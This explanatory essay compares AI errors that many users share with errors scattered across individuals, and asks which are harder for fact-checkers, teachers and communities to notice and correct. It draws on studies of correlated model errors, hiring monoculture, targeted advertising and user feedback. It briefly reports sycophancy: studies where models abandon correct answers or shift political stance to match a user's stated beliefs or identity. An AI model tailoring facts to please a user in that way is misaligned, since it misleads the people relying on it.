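# Shared and scattered AI errors: which are harder for society to correct?

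## Shared and scattered AI errors, and the steps of correcting them

Chatbots and AI search tools run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues and write answers one prediction at a time. Some of these answers are wrong. When an AI system misleads many people, it may have given them all the same wrong answer or given each a different one. It is not obvious which kind of error is harder for teachers, fact-checkers and communities to notice and correct.

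In January 2026 Google took down some of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The Guardian had found that searching for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" returned a mass of numbers that didn't account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reported that someone with liver disease might read such a summary and put off follow-up care. Everyone who typed that question was exposed to much the same misleading answer.

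Librarians, by contrast, face scattered errors, with different readers asking for different documents that don't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a large historical archive, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. According to Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, the Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it now receives by email, some of which cite records that never existed.

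### Shared errors, scattered errors and the case between

A shared error is the same wrong answer given to many users who ask about the same thing. A scattered error, which researchers also call idiosyncratic, is a wrong answer that few or no other users receive. The liver summary is a shared error, and the invented archive references are mostly scattered errors.

An inherited misconception is a shared error that AI models learned from people, many of whom already believe it. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested human participants and several language models on 28 statements about autism, some of them common myths. The people erred on 36.2% of the statements. The models did worse on average, and Google's Gemini, the weakest of them, erred on 48.7%. The myth that autistic people have no empathy, which only 15.2% of the human participants accepted, was among those on which people most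 clearly outperformed the models. Evidently, a model can learn a misconception from the public and repeat it in a stronger form.

Other shared errors spread widely because many people or institutions rely on the same model, or on models that fail alike. This state is called monoculture, and the errors it spreads are monoculture errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, study the case of hiring. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects may get no interview anywhere. An inherited misconception, such as an autism myth, also becomes a monoculture error once most people who wonder about autism ask the same chatbot.

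Some errors reach one group of users and not others, which places them between shared and scattered. The groups can differ by language. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Russia's war in Ukraine*, describes a test in which the Policy Genome project put seven questions about Russian propaganda narratives to six chatbots. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was mostly accurate when asked in English or Ukrainian, but when asked in Russian it endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of cases and gave misleading facts in 14%. Those percentages would correspond to two answers and one answer out of seven, so they show that the difference exists but not much about its size. A user's politics can have a similar effect. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that a label stating the user's identity was enough to shift the political stance of all 13 models tested.

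Users' education and fluency in English also affected the accuracy of models from 2023 and 2024. MIT researchers placed a short user biography before each question and found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were less accurate when the biography described a non-native speaker of English or someone with little schooling, as MIT News reported in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*. This is limited evidence for errors shared within a group, because a group can receive more errors than others without its members all receiving the same ones.

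### Why a model's answers vary

A language model learns a probability distribution over possible outputs, not one fixed answer to each question. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes this distribution from the sample that a user sees. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate procedure picks one. The procedure can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that some randomness can remain even at temperature zero because of the way the computing system runs the model.

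But random choice scatters errors only when the model spreads its probability over many wrong answers. If a model gives the right year for an event a probability of 30% and a single wrong year 70%, most users will receive the same wrong year. If the answer is a catalogue number and the model spreads the 70% thinly over hundreds of plausible ones, hardly any two users will receive the same wrong number.

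Answers also vary with the wording of the prompt. In a demonstration in *LLMbench* (2026), adding a full stop to a prompt produced a text that overlapped only 33% with the original response. This was one open-ended literary prompt, and chance may explain part of the difference. A model asked for a date may well give the same date in different words. False claims in the question are a more serious problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) takes questions that models answer correctly and adds a statement endorsing a wrong option, which can lead a model to abandon the right answer. These errors need not be scattered either, since users who include the same false belief in their question may well get the same false answer.

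Many products also search the web before they answer, so the answer depends on which pages turn up. Google's AI Overviews can answer a query correctly and then, seconds later, get the same query wrong, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Search can also give everyone the same error. Thomas Germain, a podcast host, published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and a day later Google presented Germain as the best hot-dog eater among them. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), which treats AI hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation, cites an AI Overview that repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

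Personalization adapts a model's answers to a user's profile, memory or past conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have memory features that do this. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) isolate the errors it causes by finding factual questions that a model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. They also had small language models act as learners and question larger models acting as teachers. Learners whose teacher had access to a user's history ended up 10.5% less accurate on average than those whose teacher did not. No people took part, so the figure is weak evidence of how much accuracy a human student would lose.

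Finally, companies replace their models. The Star reports that the AI startup Oumi ran the same 4,326 searches through Google's AI Overviews twice and found that 85% of the answers were accurate in October 2025, when the product used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when it used Gemini 3. Google objected that the test contained mistakes and did not resemble what people really search for. Whatever the exact rates, people who used AI Overviews in October and in February got answers from different models, though the product looked the same.

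### Why the answers can stay the same

Switching to another company's model often produces a similar error, and common training data is one reason. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), researchers asked four families of language models about the features of 300 writing systems. Competing organisations had built the models in different ways, yet their answers departed from the known facts in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The study attributes this to the web text on which all four were trained. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make similar errors in forecasting. It suggests overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and a similar underlying architecture as possible causes, but its comparison of errors cannot distinguish among them.

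Kim and colleagues come closer to separating the influences statistically. They found that two models agreed more in their errors if they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers controlled for those factors. As models become more accurate, they make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be more widely shared.

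Training methods push in the same direction. After a model has learned from raw text, developers usually adjust it using people's ratings of its responses. Lin stresses that this changes the same internal weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter that could be removed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that raters tend to prefer the response the unadjusted model already found more likely, even between two equally correct ones, so their ratings favour the conventional answer. According to work reviewed in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), raising the temperature afterwards does not restore the lost variety.

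*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* also found that when developers train a model further on example texts, its output can be more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data, so narrowing is not inevitable. Much of this research measures variety in stories, essays and summaries, but a model could write in one monotonous style and still make scattered factual mistakes.

### Both wrong, or wrong in the same way

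Bob Marley's home in Kingston became a museum in 1986. If one visitor hears from a chatbot that it was 1987 and another hears 1985, both are wrong, but they share an error only if they hear the same wrong year. Some studies of AI output measure how often two answers are both wrong, while others measure how often they give the same wrong answer, and it is easy to mistake one figure for the other.

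Kim and colleagues measure the narrower one by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. On one set of four-option questions, this happened about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give a third. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives an example in which four models solving a problem about a rotating object all set up the accelerating phase in the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions. The correct answer was 3,536. Independent arithmetic errors would be very unlikely to produce the same number.

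How often models give the same wrong answer depends heavily on the format of the question. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), models judge claims as true or false, so any two wrong verdicts on the same claim must be identical. On an open question with thousands of possible wrong answers, two models that erred independently would almost never match.

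Error correlation is the general term for how much more often two answers are wrong together, or wrong in the same way, than they would be if they were independent. If two models each get one question in ten wrong, independently, they will both be wrong on one question in a hundred. If they always get the same questions wrong, they will both be wrong on one in ten, even though neither is less accurate.

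### Five steps of correction

A checker is any person, group or program that tries to find wrong answers, such as a teacher, a fact-checker or a second AI model. Finding the error is only the beginning of the work:

1. Someone notices that an answer is wrong.
2. Someone identifies the cause, for example a bad web page, a common myth or a user's stored history.
3. Someone writes a correction.
4. The correction reaches the people whom the answer misled.
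5. The company behind the system makes a source fix, a change to the system itself that stops it giving the wrong answer.

Noticing an error and identifying its cause often depend on matching reports, meaning reports from different people that a checker can tell are about the same false claim.

In the liver case, some of these steps went better than others. Journalists noticed the problem, and their article served as the correction. The cause remained in dispute, because Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had found much of the information "not inaccurate" and supported by high-quality websites. The article reached the Guardian's readers, who may not have been the people who had searched for liver tests, and Gizmodo's report does not mention anyone notifying those people. Google fixed the source only narrowly, by removing the summaries for particular search phrases. Android Authority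 reported that Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust found that "lft reference range", another way of asking about liver function tests, still brought up the same information. The steps can also happen out of order, since a company can take an answer down without knowing why its model produced it.

### An illustration, and three views

The following invented example keeps the number of errors fixed and changes only their pattern. Each of 1,000 users asks an AI system the same 100 questions, and 10% of the answers are wrong, which is close to the rate Oumi measured for AI Overviews in February 2026. That makes 10,000 wrong answers out of 100,000.

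In the shared pattern, all 1,000 users get the same wrong answer to each of the same 10 questions and correct answers to the other 90. In the scattered pattern, a different set of 100 users gets wrong answers to each of the 100 questions, and nearly all of those answers differ from one another. The average user gets 10 wrong answers in either pattern. Real systems produce a mixture of the two, along with errors that only one group of users receives, so the two patterns are the ends of a range.

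There are three views on which errors are harder to correct. The first is that shared errors are harder, because when people all receive the same wrong answer, they have no conflicting answers to make anyone suspicious. The second is that scattered errors are harder, because each one misleads too few people to produce matching reports or to justify the work of a separate correction. The third is that the number of people who receive an error matters less than whether the checker makes the same mistake.

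## The case that shared errors are harder to correct

People catch many mistakes by comparing answers. A reader who finds two dates for the same battle, for example, looks in a third book. When everyone has the same wrong answer, comparing answers doesn't reveal the mistake. Those who think shared errors are harder to correct show mathematically that averaging and voting cannot remove them, and argue that people who never see a conflicting answer have no reason to start checking.

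### What averaging removes

Suppose n people each ask an AI system when a village church was built. Each estimate is the true year plus an error, and the errors average zero over many such questions. Their variance, the average of the squared errors, is σ². The correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, which is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if everyone always makes the same error.

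The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances in it. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As more people join, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ does not change. We can think of each person's error as a common part, with variance ρσ², plus a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging cancels the private parts and leaves the common part.

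If the estimates were independent, their average would have a variance of σ²/n. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number of independent estimates, meaning the size of an independent group whose average would be just as accurate:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 1,000 people whose individual estimates are typically off by 10 years, the results are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of estimates | Typical error of the average |
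|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3 years |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 3.2 years |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 8.8 years |

In the middle row, even a correlation of 0.1 makes 1,000 people only about as useful as ten independent people. Adding another million would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. The last row uses a correlation that researchers have found among AI models making forecasts, and at that level the whole crowd does little better than one person.

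The formula leaves out errors that are always in the same direction. If an AI system dated every church ten years too late, the average would also be ten years too late, whatever the value of ρ.

### What voting repairs

Many questions have no numerical answer to average, but people can still vote on them. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about votes on yes-or-no questions, now called the jury theorem. It assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

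Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to one another, so their errors are not independent. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reviews earlier work on this problem, including Ladha's 1992 result that a large majority still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters is small enough. The paper extends this result to many other voting rules and shows that the condition can hold in a social network if the network is not too densely connected. Voters can therefore copy their friends a little and still reach the right answer together, because most pairs of voters remain unconnected.

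A chatbot that everybody consults makes every pair of voters' answers correlated, so the average covariance doesn't fall as more people join. Pivato also recounts a 2004 result from Dietrich and List that if all voters draw on a few unreliable sources, even an enormous population is no more reliable than those sources taken together. Suppose 3,000 people copy their answers from three chatbots, a thousand from each, and each chatbot is independently right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 65% of the time, the same as a vote among the three chatbots.

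The difference is most extreme in the example of 1,000 users and 100 questions, with its 10,000 wrong answers. Suppose the users vote on every question and adopt the winning answer. In the scattered pattern, 900 users have the correct answer to each question and the other 100 almost all have different wrong answers, so the vote corrects all 10,000 errors. In the shared pattern, all 1,000 users have the same wrong answer to 10 of the questions, so the vote corrects none of the errors. The users also can't tell from the vote count which questions to recheck, because the vote is unanimous on all 100.

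Users could find most of the scattered errors without a full vote. Any two who compared their answers would disagree on about 19 of the 100 questions, including nearly every question where either had received a wrong answer. If the errors were shared, the two users would agree on all 100 questions, and comparing answers would reveal none of the mistakes.

Voting can also spread an error. When 70% of users have the same wrong year, as in the earlier example, a majority vote leads the other 30% to give up a correct answer. With the catalogue numbers, the right one wins with only 30% of the votes because hardly any two of the wrong ones match. So the result of a vote depends less on how accurate the individual answers are than on whether the wrong ones match.

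### Why a shared error attracts no suspicion

Few chatbot users settle questions by vote, so the argument that shared errors are harder to notice may matter more in practice. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) describes the same difficulty in finding the causes of disease. Researchers often compare people who have a disease with people who don't. If everyone is equally exposed to the cause, this comparison can't detect it and will only identify what makes some people more susceptible than others. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose argues, studies would point to genes as the cause of lung cancer, because genes would be among the few remaining differences between patients and everyone else.

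Something similar could happen with a misleading health summary. Suppose everyone in a town who searches for a symptom reads the same falsely reassuring summary, and a few of them put off seeing a doctor until it is too late. An investigator who compared those few with their neighbours might find that they lived alone or had no relatives with medical training. The summary wouldn't stand out, because the neighbours had read it too.

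Rose's remedy was to compare populations as well as individuals. Nearly everyone in Scotland drinks soft water, so a study within Scotland could not show whether soft water is linked to deaths from heart disease. Researchers did find a link when they compared towns across the United Kingdom, where the water varies. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, adds that the level of comparison also affects which solution people choose. Comparing individuals within a village with dirty water might lead to advice about boiling it, while comparing villages might lead to a clean supply. For AI errors, the advice to boil water corresponds to sending users a correction, and the clean supply corresponds to fixing the error at its source.

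Finding a shared AI error in this way requires comparing the system's users with people who got their information elsewhere, which becomes harder as more people rely on the same system. But the analogy with disease is limited, because epidemiologists have to infer a hidden cause from patterns of illness, whereas anyone who doubts a chatbot's date can look it up. People can't detect a shared error by comparing their chatbot answers only with one another, but they can detect it by checking a reliable reference book. The Guardian's journalists found the misleading liver summaries even though everyone who searched saw much the same thing.

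Messeri and Crockett (2024) worry in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that reliance on AI could weaken such outside checks in science. They describe two monocultures. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools and neglect the rest. In a monoculture of knowers, AI tools with one standpoint replace people with many. Both produce illusions, in which scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test, or believe their tools have no standpoint.

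Messeri and Crockett's best evidence about noticing shared errors comes from history. When nearly all scientists came from the same demographic groups, they mistook their common standpoint for an objective view, and its assumptions became identifiable only after other people entered the profession. The two researchers told Scientific American that a group with many kinds of minds is more likely to spot false assumptions. Messeri and Crockett also warn that combining many models built to predict rather than explain could make it hard to trace an error to its source, or even to recognise that there is one.

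This is an argument about how science might develop, not a measurement of errors in fields that have adopted AI. It also covers more than wrong answers, since a field could get every answer right and still be a monoculture of knowing if nobody asked the questions its tools handle badly.

### Monoculture in hiring

Economists and computer scientists have analyzed the harms of monoculture in most detail for hiring. The usual worry about monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

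In their main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose must take the second name on the list. If it had an independent list, it would often get that list's first choice. Under many standard assumptions about how rankings go wrong, the first choice on an independent list is better on average than the second choice on a shared list of equal accuracy.

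When two firms hire with the same algorithm, they lose the independence of separate evaluators, and this loss can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the ranking errors, there is always an algorithm for which this happens. It is more accurate than the human evaluators, and each firm would choose it whatever the other did, but the two firms would hire better people between them if both kept their evaluators. They remark that the harm "might be difficult to notice" because it can continue at a low level without any dramatic failure. A firm that tested the algorithm against its own evaluator would correctly find that the algorithm was better.

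The losses in the worked examples are small. With three candidates and one common type of error, the quality of the people hired falls by about 4%. In an example with three firms, each firm's expected benefit falls from roughly 0.552 to 0.551. Under another standard model of ranking errors, monoculture has no effect, and in one case with 15 candidates a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The theorem proves that shared errors can cancel out a gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

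Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at the applicant's side. They study outcome homogenization, which is the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. Their measure is a ratio:

(share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

The ratio is 1 if the systems fail people independently, and 10 if two systems fail the same tenth of them. The measure also works with questions instead of people. For any two of the 1,000 users in the example above, the ratio is about 1 in the scattered pattern and 10 in the shared one, although every user has the same number of wrong answers.

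Bommasani and colleagues then tested whether systems with common components fail the same people. Using census and credit records, they trained simple models for several tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job or health insurance. They trained the models for the different tasks either on the same people's records or on different people's records from the same dataset. Sharing the records generally raised the ratio. The error rates were almost identical either way, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

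Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. In the image experiments, models trained from scratch on one dataset failed the same people more often than models adapted from a common base, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect the common base's broader training kept the adapted models from picking up the quirks of the smaller dataset. Reliance on a common model is therefore a reason to check for shared errors, but it doesn't prove they exist.

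Bommasani and colleagues also list obstacles to the later steps of correction. Companies seldom disclose which vendors or datasets they use, so outsiders can't easily find the common cause. Measuring the overlap requires linking one person's results across several companies, which privacy rules may prevent. A company may also be unable to remove the overlap alone, and may have little reason to try. These obstacles are greatest when models from different companies make the same errors, because if everyone uses one chatbot, the company that runs it can at least change it.

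A rejected applicant can try another firm, just as a doubtful user can ask for a second answer. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyze when trying again helps. If each firm trains its model on independent data and wrongly rejects a particular applicant with probability q, the chance that k firms all do so is q to the power k. With three firms and a q of one in ten, that chance is one in a thousand, but it stays at one in ten if all three use the same model.

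Cohen and colleagues distinguish failures caused by random choices during training from failures caused by the data. Retraining on the same data can fix the first kind by producing a model that correctly judges an applicant the first one got wrong. But if a small group of qualified people is missing from the data that all the models learn from, every model may reject them, and the only general remedy is more data. Much the same should apply when someone asks a chatbot the same question twice. The second answer may expose an error that came from a random draw, but it is unlikely to expose one that the model learned from its training text.

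### Who loses from a shared mistake

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) finds that applicants benefit on average when every firm makes the same mistakes. In its model, many firms hire from a large pool of applicants, who have their own preferences among the firms. When all firms use the same score, anyone who gets one offer gets offers from every firm and can take the job they like best. When firms score applicants independently, people more often end up at a firm lower on their list. The number of jobs is the same either way, so the same number of applicants go without one, though not the same applicants.

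Firms do worse under monoculture. When they judge independently, an applicant needs only one firm to recognise their ability, and with many firms a strong applicant is almost certain to find one. As long as extreme misjudgements are rare enough, the market hires almost exactly the best people, even if each firm judges poorly. Under monoculture, some strong applicants get no offers and weaker ones take their places. But a more recent analysis, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

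These results weaken the claim that monoculture is bad for everyone, but they apply poorly to false information. A job market has a fixed number of places, so unfairly rejecting one applicant leaves a place for another, whereas giving one person a wrong answer doesn't give anyone else a correct one. Peng and Garg also point out that their results do not address the worry that monoculture could spread a racial or socioeconomic bias to every firm.

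Their model does support the case against shared errors in another way. Independent firms correct each other's mistakes without exchanging information, because many of them assess each applicant. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually gets one judgement, and no market combines it with others.

### How varied AI answers are

If conflicting answers alert people to errors, it matters how often people could encounter such answers. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Copenhagen, measured the variety of claims made by 27 language models. The researchers gave each model 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million separate claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

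The researchers then calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity of the groups, a measure that ecologists use for species. Like the effective number of estimates, it discounts repetition. It is e raised to the power −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of claims in each group. The result is 100 if a model makes 100 different claims equally often, and much lower if it makes a few of those claims most of the time.

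Every model produced less varied claims than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. GPT-5, the most varied model, had an average variety score of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the search results, so the search results were at least 18.7% more varied than any model's claims. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure from these scores is about 16%.

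Some of the study's findings are encouraging for people who worry about uniform answers. In three of the four model families, newer models gave more varied claims than older ones. Models also gave much more varied claims when the researchers supplied them with retrieved web pages, which many chatbots now find themselves. But larger models gave less varied claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more. For five of the eight countries in a further comparison, the models' claims about local topics reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one. A mistake common in English-language writing might therefore go unchallenged even where local sources contradict it.

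But Wright and colleagues measured the diversity of claims, not their accuracy. A model that gave every user the same ten correct facts would score badly, while one that invented a new falsehood for each user would score very well. The scores show how much answers can differ, but some of those differences are between true statements that don't conflict. One person also doesn't see all the variety in 40 web pages. Someone who opens only the first search result may find no more disagreement than someone who asks a chatbot.

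### Answers that nobody compares

Averaging answers, voting on them and becoming suspicious when they disagree all require someone to compare them. Most chatbot answers are never compared. A person asks a question alone, reads the reply and acts on it without learning what the system told anyone else. In that case, a scattered error is no easier to notice than a shared one, because the person has no conflicting answer.

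Scattered errors can be much easier to correct when people compare answers, as when a class goes over its homework together. This advantage shrinks in proportion as people compare fewer answers. If the 1,000 users in the example checked only one answer in a hundred against another user's, they would catch about 100 of the 10,000 scattered errors and none of the shared ones, leaving about 9,900 scattered errors undetected.

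## The case that scattered errors are harder to correct

When an AI system gives one person a wrong answer that nobody else receives, the answer usually stays in a private conversation, where fact-checkers can't find it and nobody else who might know better reads it. Correcting it helps only one person. Because nobody outside the AI company can count such errors, nobody can say how common they are or whether they justify the effort of looking for them.

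The Guardian's journalists could check the misleading liver summaries because anyone who typed the same phrase saw much the same thing. If each patient had instead received a different wrong range, a journalist who heard about one case and typed the phrase might have seen a correct range and had nothing to report. The patient might also have been unable to reproduce the original answer.

The fullest version of this argument is about online advertising, so applying it to chatbots means extending it. Two other works, one on "careless speech" and one on AI hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), are directly about chatbots.

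### Complaints on other people's behalf

Advertising regulators have mostly relied on complaints to find out about harmful adverts. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues write in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (2021) that the people who complain about an advert are usually not the people it misleads. A financial adviser might report an advert for a fraudulent tax service, or a teacher might report a fashion advert that plays on teenagers' insecurities about their bodies. Both know enough to recognise the problem, and they worry about people who may not.

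This works only if the adviser and the teacher see the adverts. Everyone who buys a printed newspaper sees the same ones, but two people who read the same newspaper online usually see different ones, because an automated system picks them using data about each reader. Milano and colleagues use the term "personal context" for the facts about a person together with the content that person sees. Targeting hides each person's context from everyone else. The adviser never sees the tax advert, so can't complain on behalf of the people who do. The researchers call this lack of shared context epistemic fragmentation.

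It differs from a filter bubble, in which a system mostly shows people views like their own. Someone could see a wide variety of adverts and still not know what other people see. More variety would deal with the bubble, but the adviser still wouldn't see the tax advert.

The usual responses to harmful targeting are to make consumers more alert and to have regulators or platforms search for bad adverts. Milano and colleagues think neither is enough. They give the example of a car advert that uses a sexist stereotype and reaches only people who agree with the stereotype, who are unlikely to complain. Searching for bad adverts is expensive, and regulators would need data on who saw which adverts, which raises privacy problems.

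They prefer a "civic model", in which people can see parts of one another's contexts. Platforms could show each advert to some people outside its target group, limit the share of adverts they target, or stop targeting altogether. Researchers could also collect what different people see. The Markup, a news organisation, planned to pay volunteers to use a browser that recorded the adverts they saw, but Facebook moved to shut the project down on privacy grounds.

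### From adverts to chatbots

Milano and colleagues expect the same problem wherever an online system filters and personalizes what each user sees. Chatbot answers are in one respect harder for outsiders to see than adverts, because the major advertising platforms keep collections of the adverts they run, whereas normally only the user and the company can see a chatbot's answers.

Users may not fully know what context a chatbot has about them either. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had stored about 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit instruction from the user. The article notes that no study has directly tested how personalization affects the news that chatbots present.

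Other researchers already apply the idea to chatbots. *AI Pandering* reports an experiment in which language models posed as people with different politics and talked to chatbots about subjects such as vaccine safety. The chatbots' stated confidence in the same facts varied with the user's apparent ideology, which the preprint describes as reinforcing epistemic fragmentation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that common knowledge may erode if everyone relies on a differently personalized system, although it also describes an opposite risk from training on everyone's combined preferences.

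But the argument about adverts applies to any error that people receive in private, including shared ones, because a thousand people could all get the same wrong answer without knowing about the others. Scattered errors are, however, harder for a checker to reproduce. A teacher who doubts an answer can put the pupil's question to the chatbot, and will probably see the error if it is shared. If the error came from randomness in the chatbot's output or from the pupil's stored history, the teacher may well see a correct answer and conclude that the pupil misread the original.

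### Mistakes that only an expert would notice

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) defines a model's answer to a factual question as careless speech if readers would reasonably take the answer as factual and it has at least one of several flaws. These flaws include false statements, missing context, one-sided sources, references that don't match the text and no sign of uncertainty. An answer can therefore be careless speech even if every sentence in it is true.

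These researchers worry more about small mistakes that only an expert would detect than about blatant falsehoods. When ChatGPT wrote a pirate-style biography of one of the lead authors, it gave the wrong birthplace. Hardly anyone except that author could spot the mistake.

Such mistakes are harder to catch in private conversations. The financial adviser could protect other people because printed adverts reach experts and non-experts alike. A chatbot's answer about tax reaches only the person who asked, and they probably asked because they didn't know the answer.

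Even public errors can survive when few people read them. Wachter and colleagues describe how a teenager in the United States who didn't speak Scots wrote most of the Scots-language Wikipedia by looking up individual words in a dictionary and keeping the English sentence structure. The entries got little scrutiny because so few people visited them, and a chatbot answer usually has only one reader.

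The law already deals with some false statements, such as libel, that do obvious damage to someone. According to Wachter and colleagues, careless speech mostly does small harms that build up over time and are hard to measure. They propose a legal duty on AI companies to reduce it, which would apply even if users didn't notice mistakes and complain. But they are also concerned about shared answers, because they fear that models will repeat majority accounts of history and science until minority accounts disappear. Their work gives clearer support to the view that subtle errors are hard to correct than to the view that scattered errors are.

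### No author to challenge

*New sources of inaccuracy?* suggests that people may be less likely to challenge hallucinations because they have no identifiable author or agenda. Fact-checking also developed as a response to claims with a clear human source. A fact-checker can ask a politician for evidence, or warn readers that a website has published false stories before, but can do neither with a claim that a chatbot made up for one user.

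The commentary offers this as an idea for researchers to test and has no measurements of its own. The lack of an author also doesn't distinguish scattered errors from shared ones, because a made-up answer has no author whether one person receives it or a million do.

Someone may still be responsible for the answer. The same commentary mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot misled a customer about fares for bereaved travellers. The customer took the airline to a tribunal, where one complaint was enough without matching reports from other people. But this customer had money at stake and knew which company to blame. Someone who hears the wrong opening year for a museum has little reason to complain and may never find out it was wrong.

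### How often users object

If only one person sees an error, its discovery depends on that person. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal et al., 2025) studied 96 people who used a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp. The researchers sampled about 360 queries and judged about 9% of the answers unacceptable, usually because they were inaccurate. In nearly two-thirds of those cases the user showed no sign of doubt, not even by rephrasing the question. Most of these unchallenged errors came well after the user's first conversations, so people weren't just trying the service out. The two-thirds figure rests on only about 30 bad answers, however.

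Warnings may do little to make users question a chatbot's responses. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a system flagged some chatbot responses but at first didn't show users the flags. Users asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the flagged responses. When they could see the flags, they did so after 10.8%, but the increase per participant was not statistically significant.

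Users seem to report an answer to the company less often than they question it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of records from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. This suggests that few users will interrupt their work to give feedback. The figure doesn't measure how often people report wrong answers, because it includes praise and most of the answers may have been correct.

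### A model of matching reports

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A checker corrects an error after receiving three matching reports. Suppose m people hold the same wrong answer, and each of them independently reports it with probability r. The checker will receive mr reports on average. When m is large and r is small, the number of reports approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of at least three reports is 1 minus the chances of none, one and two:

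1 − e^(−mr) × [1 + mr + (mr)²/2]

With r at 0.5%, close to the rate at which the Google developers gave feedback, the results are as follows.

| People who hold the error | Average number of reports | Chance that the checker acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.05 | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The chance that an error prompts a correction falls faster than the number of people who hold it. Cutting that number from 1,000 to 100 makes a correction about 60 times less likely. An error that only one person holds never prompts a correction, because a correction requires reports from three different people.

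In the earlier example of 1,000 users and 10,000 wrong answers, the checker will act on eight or nine of the 10 shared errors on average, and 10 corrections would fix every wrong answer. If the errors are scattered, fixing them all could take up to 10,000 separate corrections, and the checker won't start because hardly any two reports match.

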